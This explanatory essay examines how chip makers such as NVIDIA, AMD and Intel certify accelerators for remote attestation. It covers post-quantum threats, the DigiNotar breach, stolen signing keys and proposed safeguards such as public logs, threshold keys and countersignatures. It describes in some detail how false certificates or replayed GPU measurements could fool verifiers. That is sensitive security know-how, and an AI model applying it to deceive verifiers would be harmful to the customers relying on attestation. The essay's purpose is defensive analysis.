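On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners and vendors of national security systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency's reasons included both quantum computers and discoveries by AI companies. Hive Systems reports that leading AI companies had privately told the agency of findings that affect some encryption in use today. Nobody has published the details. The NSA and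 two other government bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The advisory left the deadlines unchanged but told organisations to triage equipment they can't patch. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An accelerator with elliptic-curve boot code and no second identity key could fit that description.

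The advisory may matter most for Intel. According to Hive Systems, it tells organisations to flag every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but still allows 2048-bit RSA in older systems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes this as a sign that 256-bit curves may be weaker than people thought. If so, attackers could forge Intel's P-256 certificates before NVIDIA's P-384 ones, and might need only ordinary computers. The NSA hasn't confirmed this, and other experts point out that the agency discouraged small curves years ago.

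AI has also advanced attacks on RSA. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude to adapt factoring software for GPUs and broke an 896-bit RSA key. Hive Systems concludes that anyone who can rent a data centre full of GPUs can now break 1024-bit keys. The 4096-bit keys in AMD's CAs are still far too long for this method to break.

New attacks can weaken post-quantum algorithms too. In late November Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. It doesn't break either algorithm in practice, and 21 independent cryptographers who reviewed it agreed that the attack is theoretical. But Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

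This result is awkward for chip makers, who are about to build ML-DSA into silicon. If someone improves the attack during the 2030s, a chip with only an ML-DSA identity will be in the same position as today's P-384 chips. Dual signatures would help only while elliptic curves remain secure. SLH-DSA would be a safer second choice because it relies on hash functions instead of lattices, but its signatures are large. Five public keys and signatures at its highest security level take about 149 kilobytes even in the compact version, roughly four times as much as ML-DSA-87.

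A maker could limit the overhead of SLH-DSA by using it only for the root and intermediate CAs, which sign far less often than the chips do. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft of additional SLH-DSA settings for keys that sign a limited number of times. If ML-DSA were broken, the maker could still use those CAs to certify new device keys, provided the boot code had left firmware a secret from which to derive them.

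## The risks of a single vendor certificate authority

New algorithms would make NVIDIA's signatures harder to forge, but NVIDIA would still be the only company that can certify its GPUs as genuine. It holds the root key, controls the factory CAs and decides which certificates to revoke. AMD and Intel have the same control over the certificates for their own processors. A customer who relies on these certificates therefore depends on the maker's honesty and security, and on the government that can give it orders.

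### What a sole certificate authority can do

| What happens | Who would notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The CA certifies a false device | Perhaps nobody outside the CA | The false certificate, if someone keeps a copy |
| It refuses to certify a real device | The device's holder, immediately | A working chip without a certificate |
| It revokes a certificate wrongly | The owner, at the next status check | A signed revocation with a date and perhaps a reason |
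| It favours some customers | Other customers, if they compare their treatment | Contracts, delays and conflicting status answers |
| It obeys a secret government order | The staff who carry it out | The order, which a court may have sealed |
| Intruders use its signing keys | Its own staff, or a customer who finds an impossible chip | Server logs, unless the intruders altered them |
| It closes its service | Everyone who uses it | A public notice or a dead server |

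A false certificate is harder for owners to notice than a refusal to issue one, because everything seems to work. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a hospital's data and obtains an NVIDIA certificate for a key on an ordinary server. The server can then impersonate an H100 and report the firmware measurements that NVIDIA publishes. Because every check passes, the hospital's protected virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the server and sends it patient records, which the agency can read.

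Favouritism can also be hard to prove. A status server could report the same certificate as good to one cloud company and revoked to its competitor, with a valid signature on each answer. The companies would discover the difference only by comparing saved answers, but those answers would be strong evidence because NVIDIA could not plausibly deny signing them.

### Why makers sign for their own chips

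There are good reasons to leave certification to the maker. Trust in a chip's first certificate depends on the production line, which the maker controls, and the maker knows which chips passed their tests and which it scrapped. With a single CA, auditors have one set of procedures to examine and customers have one company to hold responsible. Every additional CA needs its own signing keys, which an attacker might steal.

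Customers have to trust the manufacturer regardless of who runs the certificate authority. NVIDIA designs the silicon and signs the firmware, so it could compromise its customers' security without forging a certificate.

Each of these arguments has limits. The maker's ability to observe a new chip matters most for the first certificate. Once a chip has a key, anyone with access to the chip can challenge it and record the public key. Even for the first certificate, an outside inspector could observe the same production line. NVIDIA relies on other companies to fabricate its chips.

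A single CA is simpler to audit but harder to punish. If a website CA behaves badly, browsers can stop trusting it, and its customers can buy certificates elsewhere. But a cloud company that stopped trusting NVIDIA's root would reject every NVIDIA GPU it owned, unless it had already certified them itself.

Whether extra CAs add risk depends on how verifiers use them. Suppose two CAs each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their signing key to an attacker in a given year, and the two risks are independent. If verifiers accept a certificate from either CA, the chance that an attacker can forge one is 1.99 per cent. If they require both signatures, it is 0.01 per cent, though the real figure would be higher because both CAs might use the same faulty equipment. Requiring both signatures also makes delays more likely. If each CA is offline for ten hours a year, at different times, there are twenty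 hours a year when new chips have to wait for certificates.

Customers must already trust the maker to build the chip honestly, but relying on it to certify the chip's identity adds different risks. A backdoor in the silicon takes long preparation and ends up in chips that anyone can buy and examine, while a false certificate takes minutes to make and can target one customer. Even an honest maker can lose a key, receive a government order or close a service.

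### How far other verifiers depend on NVIDIA

A verification service run by another company may still depend on the chip vendor's data. Intel Trust Authority, which can check CPUs and GPUs together, relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status even when it uses a local verifier. If NVIDIA marked a genuine GPU as revoked, Intel's service would have no independent record to check the revocation against.

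NVIDIA also controls access to these inputs. It announced that its status, reference-value and attestation services would require API keys, which are credentials tied to an account, from 15 August 2025. It said it would limit the rate of requests made without one. Intel's June 2026 documentation still describes the key as optional for attestation but warns that NVIDIA may slow or interrupt service to customers who don't supply one. A long delay can make the check fail, because the verifier's nonce may expire before the check finishes.

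Access also depends on contracts. NVIDIA requires a commercial licence to include its attestation software in a paid service. It provides a free version for research, "AS-IS" and without enterprise support. The product terms cover remote attestation, reference values and certificate status together, so a contract dispute could affect all three.

These conditions are ordinary for a commercial service, and limits on anonymous requests help protect it from overload. They also let NVIDIA slow or refuse one cloud company's checks while serving its competitors, without revoking any certificates. A customer could reduce this risk by negotiating guaranteed access and keeping copies of recent status responses.

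### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites, government services and legally binding signatures. In 2011 an intruder took over its servers and issued false certificates, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's web servers |
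| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that contains the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | A routine check finds false certificates, and DigiNotar starts revoking them |
| 4 August | Mass use of a false Google certificate begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A customer of an Iranian internet provider posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
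| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The attackers used the Google certificate to impersonate Google and could intercept people's email and passwords. DigiNotar's status server received requests about this certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. It returned "good" more than 650,000 times because it was set to return that status for any serial number it did not recognise, which was standard behaviour at the time.

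DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent it signing requests. Someone had to activate each key with a smartcard before the module could sign with it. Fox-IT found that some of DigiNotar's CAs were generating revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key. The intruder may therefore have been able to use keys that were already active.

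The investigators could not establish how many certificates the intruder had made. They identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the logs, which the servers stored locally. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* says the serial number of the Google certificate was missing from the CA's records. On 1 September DigiNotar changed its status server to answer "revoked" for every serial number not in its records. This could still miss a forgery, because the CA's software may have been able to issue a second certificate with the serial number of a real one.

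Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A customer renting an H100 normally has no equivalent check. An operator's own list of enrolled chips would let it check machines it already has, but not new deliveries.

Ending trust in DigiNotar was hard even though its customers could go to other CAs. Its certificates for Dutch government services stayed valid until 28 September, 25 days after the government publicly withdrew its trust. DigiNotar revoked most of its remaining public certificates on 1 November but left out some that the tax authority used. The authority had added other security measures and accepted the remaining risk. Owners of NVIDIA GPUs would be under greater pressure to keep trusting a compromised CA because no other company could issue replacement certificates.

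### NVIDIA's stolen code-signing keys, 2022

NVIDIA has lost signing keys too, though not the ones that certify GPUs. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and later leaked two code-signing certificates with their private keys. NVIDIA had used these to sign its software so that Windows could verify it was authentic. Criminals later used the certificates, which had expired, to sign malware.

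The stolen keys could make a malicious driver look like NVIDIA's. The theft shows that a company can lose a key it no longer uses while software elsewhere still accepts that key's signatures. Device certificates lead to a different root, so the stolen keys could not make an ordinary computer look like an H100, and the theft doesn't show that NVIDIA's device CA was weak.

Completely blocking the two certificates during the cleanup would also have blocked old but legitimate drivers signed with them. NVIDIA would face the same problem on a larger scale if it had to revoke a factory CA.

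### Intel's closed attestation service, 2025

A CA can also fail its customers by retiring a service. Intel's older attestation system for SGX used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme that let a processor prove it was genuine without revealing which processor it was. Customers sent the processor's report to Intel, which checked it.

Intel limited access to the development version of the service on 29 September 2024 and closed every version on 2 April 2025, the date given in its *End of Life Announcement*. Intel explained that many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes and that its newer products supported only a different system.

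When Intel retired its verification service for EPID, it offered two replacements, Trust Authority and a system that lets customers run their own verifiers with certificates from Intel. This was a reasonable way to replace an old product, but Intel no longer verified reports from processors that supported only EPID, even though those processors still worked and their keys were intact.

If NVIDIA stopped answering status queries for an old GPU model, strict verifiers would reject those GPUs long before their certificates expire in 9999. NVIDIA could let owners keep verifying them by publishing a final signed revocation list and all the reference values for that model, but nobody would be able to revoke a key stolen later.

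### Public logs

A public log would force a CA to show outsiders every certificate it issues. Major browsers already reject new website certificates that their CAs have not submitted to public logs. A similar log could work for GPUs.

1. NVIDIA sends each new device certificate to a log that another organisation runs.
2. The log hashes every certificate. It then hashes the results together in pairs until a single top hash remains.
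3. The log signs the top hash, with the date and the number of certificates, and publishes it.
4. The server containing the GPU presents the certificate with a short proof that it is in the log.
5. The verifier checks the proof and rejects a GPU whose certificate is missing.

For a log of four certificates with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the top hash is

H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)),

where ‖ joins two values. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the server supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The verifier hashes the certificate to get *h*₃, combines it with these values and compares the result with the published top hash. A log of two million certificates would need a proof of only 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

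The log's operator can add certificates but cannot remove or change one without being caught. Outside monitors keep each top hash and ask the operator for proof that every later version of the log still contains the earlier one. If NVIDIA made a false certificate and persuaded the operator to delete it after use, this proof would fail. The operator might still show one version to the victim and another to everyone else. Verifiers can guard against this by accepting a top hash only if several independent monitors have also signed it.

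Verifiers would therefore reject a secret certificate unless it appeared in the log, where anyone could see it. However, people who saw it might not recognise it as false. Google can search a log for website certificates that carry its name but that it never requested, whereas a GPU that doesn't exist has no owner to check the log for false certificates.

Auditors could compare the log with factory records, or ask to see the chips behind some of the entries. These checks would work well against mass forgery but poorly against a few targeted fakes. If 3 of 100,003 certificates are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random has only a 3 per cent chance of finding one. The log would be more useful after an attack, because the victim could show investigators a certificate that NVIDIA could not deny issuing.

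NVIDIA would have a commercial objection to a public log of its certificates. If a factory's CA added 9,000 certificates one week and 4,000 the next, competitors and investors would learn of the slowdown almost immediately. The certificates don't name buyers, so the log would not directly reveal who bought the GPUs. Publishing only hashes would hide the details of each certificate but not the number of certificates. Adding dummy entries would hide the number but give a dishonest insider somewhere to hide false certificates. Publishing in monthly batches would be a better compromise, although new GPUs would have to wait for the next batch or spend their first weeks without proof that their certificates are in the log.

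NVIDIA could log revocations in the same way. Every customer would then see the same status for a GPU, and a sudden revocation of one company's fleet would be visible. If NVIDIA closed its service, anyone with a copy of the log could still check which certificates it had issued and revoked.

A log would not force NVIDIA to certify a real chip or reverse a wrongful revocation. It also would not detect someone who had copied a real GPU's key, because they would not need a new certificate. AMD or Intel might likewise be able to sign reports as an existing processor, without adding anything to the log, by misusing the secrets from which each company computes its processors' public keys.

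### Shared signing keys

NVIDIA could also divide a signing key so that no single organisation can use it. Suppose NVIDIA, an independent laboratory and a regulator want any two of them to be able to sign. If the private key is *x*, they can choose a random number *a* and use these shares:

NVIDIA: *x* + *a*

Laboratory: *x* + 2*a*

Regulator: *x* + 3*a*.

One share reveals nothing about *x*, because *a* could be any number, but two shares determine *x*. Doubling NVIDIA's share and subtracting the laboratory's share gives *x*. (The real calculation uses remainders after division by a very large prime.) In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the holders combine the parts without reconstructing *x*. With elliptic curves, the result is an ordinary signature that existing verifiers can check.

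The three organisations should also create the key jointly. If NVIDIA made the whole key and then divided it, the others could not be sure that it had deleted the original. Dividing NVIDIA's existing root key would have the same weakness, so the arrangement needs a new root.

If signing required any two of three key holders, a thief would have to break into two organisations, and a government could not obtain a false signature by giving orders to NVIDIA alone. A government that controlled two of the holders could still obtain one. Signing could also continue if one holder refused to take part or went out of business.

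The root is the easiest key to share because it rarely signs anything. But if NVIDIA alone controls the factory CAs below the root, it can still certify false GPUs. Sharing the factory keys would prevent this, but the laboratory would have to help sign thousands of certificates a day while seeing only a public key for each. The laboratory would need other evidence, such as a daily count of finished chips from the factory, so that it could refuse to sign more certificates than there were chips.

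Shared keys will also be harder to use after the move to post-quantum algorithms. ML-DSA often needs several attempts to produce a signature, and the holders would have to make each attempt together without revealing their shares to one another.

### A second CA's countersignature

With a countersignature, each organisation keeps its own complete signing key. The maker and a second CA both certify the same device key, and the verifier requires both certificates. This differs from an owner-issued certificate, which the owner's verifiers accept in place of the maker's.

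A countersignature is only as reliable as the second CA's evidence. If the second CA signed every key NVIDIA sent without checking, it would also sign any false ones. The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity notes that an operator may be able to use evidence of a device's authenticity other than the maker's certificate. For example, a second CA could test each GPU in person, either at the end of the production line or when it reaches the customer.

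Some hardware can already store the extra certificate. NVIDIA lets customers add their own certificate chains to the BlueField-3 network processor, but not to the external roots of trust in its Blackwell switch trays. If a device has no room, the second CA can deliver the certificate directly to verifiers.

The countersignature protects against theft of the maker's key and a secret order to the maker. But it makes wrongful refusal more likely, because either CA can now block a chip. An appeal procedure would reduce that risk, as would adding a third CA and requiring only two of the three signatures. Since both CAs certify the same chip key, a thief who copies that key from the chip can use both certificates.

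### Outside audits

DigiNotar shows that a clean audit may prove little. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified the company's services on 1 November 2010 for three years, with yearly checks. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network less than eight months later. On 14 September 2011, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended the company's accreditation for legally binding signatures. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reports that OPTA concluded DigiNotar had broken the law and failed to meet quite a few points of the technical standard behind its accreditation.

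An emergency investigation at DigiNotar also missed much of the damage. On 27 July an outside security firm reported that the intruder had compromised some of the CA servers, but Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight. OPTA named PricewaterhouseCoopers as DigiNotar's regular auditor but did not identify it as the firm behind the July report.

An audit of a chip CA should go beyond written procedures. Besides matching the number of signatures to the number of finished chips, the auditor could buy GPUs anonymously and test them. The module's records should go to a separate machine that the CA's staff cannot alter. NVIDIA's public site for device certificates links to a page for reporting problems and to its certificate policies, which an auditor could check its practices against.

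Audits are best at finding bad habits, such as leaving signing keys active overnight, but a yearly audit is unlikely to catch one false certificate. An auditor in the same country as the CA may also receive the same secret orders. Auditors also can't make a company keep a service open.

### Recognising a GPU without the maker's key

These remedies all start from a key that the maker put in the chip or certified. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) instead identify a GPU from tiny delays in its circuits. Reading a piece of memory takes longer from some of the GPU's many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), than from others. A customer can measure these delays by running a small program, without special access to the machine.

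The program times one SM at a time and builds a map of the delays between SMs and regions of memory. It then reduces the measurements to a summary and creates a "topology certificate":

*C* = H(source) ‖ H(config) ‖ H(*S*) ‖ H(*R*) ‖ *M*.

The first two hashes cover the program and its settings. *S* is the summary, *R* is the full set of measurements, and *M* contains the device's details and the rule for judging the result. A verifier checks the hashes and applies the rule to the summary, so it doesn't need its own GPU.

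The measurements were very stable. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and made 358 maps. The typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The method also distinguished between types of GPU:

| GPU | Groups of SMs | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---:|
| V100 | None found | None found |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
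| B200 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles |

An operator who rented out a V100 as a B200 would therefore have trouble producing the right pattern. The paper also estimates location from network delays, and placed the B200 within 44 km of its stated data centre.

The evidence that the method can identify an individual GPU is much weaker. In the main test, software assigned all 358 SMs from two GPUs to the right GPU. But the GPUs were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the SMs would have told them apart. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research to argue that two GPUs of the same model also differ. A register of H100s would need to tell millions of them apart. Even if two H100s had only a one-in-a-million chance of matching, comparing a GPU with two million others would produce about two false matches.

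A topology certificate also lacks a secret. Despite its name, it consists of hashes and carries no signature. Anyone who has measured a GPU once can save its map and present it from another computer. The paper argues that the map prevents relay attacks because a substitute GPU would have different delays, but this assumes that the substitute reports its own measurements. A dishonest operator controls the software beneath the customer's program and could report the saved measurements instead. The verifier could ask for different measurements each time, but someone with a detailed map might be able to simulate the answers.

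Topology certificates therefore cannot replace a signed identity. They could give customers a rough check on GPUs that don't support attestation, including most consumer models. They could also help expose a false NVIDIA certificate if a supposed H200 lacked the memory layout of a real one. Alpay and Alpay consider the maker's attestation stronger when it is available.

### When a state distrusts the maker's government

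Suppose a country runs 20,000 accelerators made by a company in a rival country, under an agreement that lets both sides check them. The country running the accelerators fears that the maker's government will order the company to issue false certificates or revoke real ones. The maker's government fears that a certificate authority (CA) under the other country's control would certify decoys while the real accelerators worked elsewhere. Neither side can therefore accept a CA that the other controls alone.

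They could instead build a joint identity on top of the maker's certificates.

1. Inspectors from both countries challenge every accelerator when it arrives, with its server disconnected from outside networks.
2. Each country's CA signs the same list of public keys.
3. Verifiers accept an accelerator only if both signatures cover its key.
4. A revocation takes effect for joint checks only when both CAs sign it. The country that proposes it has to state a reason in a shared log.
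5. Both countries keep the list, the log and the verification software on their own servers.

At one minute per accelerator, the first step would take a single team about 333 hours. After that, neither country could add a false device or remove a real one without the other. The joint checks would continue even if the maker closed its status service. Either country could still stop trusting an accelerator for its own purposes, but it could not make the other's verifiers reject it.

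The two CAs would also need a rule for disputes. If one country reports a stolen key and the other refuses to revoke it, the log could mark the accelerator as disputed until inspectors have examined it. Without such a rule, a country could protect a cloned accelerator by refusing to sign the revocation.

The joint list does not help if someone copied a key before the inspection. The maker might have kept a copy, or the rival, which physically holds the accelerators, might extract one. On chips with Caliptra's two field-entropy slots, each country could fill one slot with a random value that it kept secret from the other. The maker's copy of the factory secret would then not be enough to clone the chip, although the rival could still attack the fuses in its own laboratory. The H100's fused key does not allow the countries to add secret values in this way.

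Both countries would also have to agree on the firmware. The maker could let the rival's experts inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved firmware. This inspection would not rule out a hidden circuit of the kind China suspected in the H20. The rival could open a random sample of chips, examine them under a microscope and compare them with the design, but this would destroy the sample and could miss a small change.
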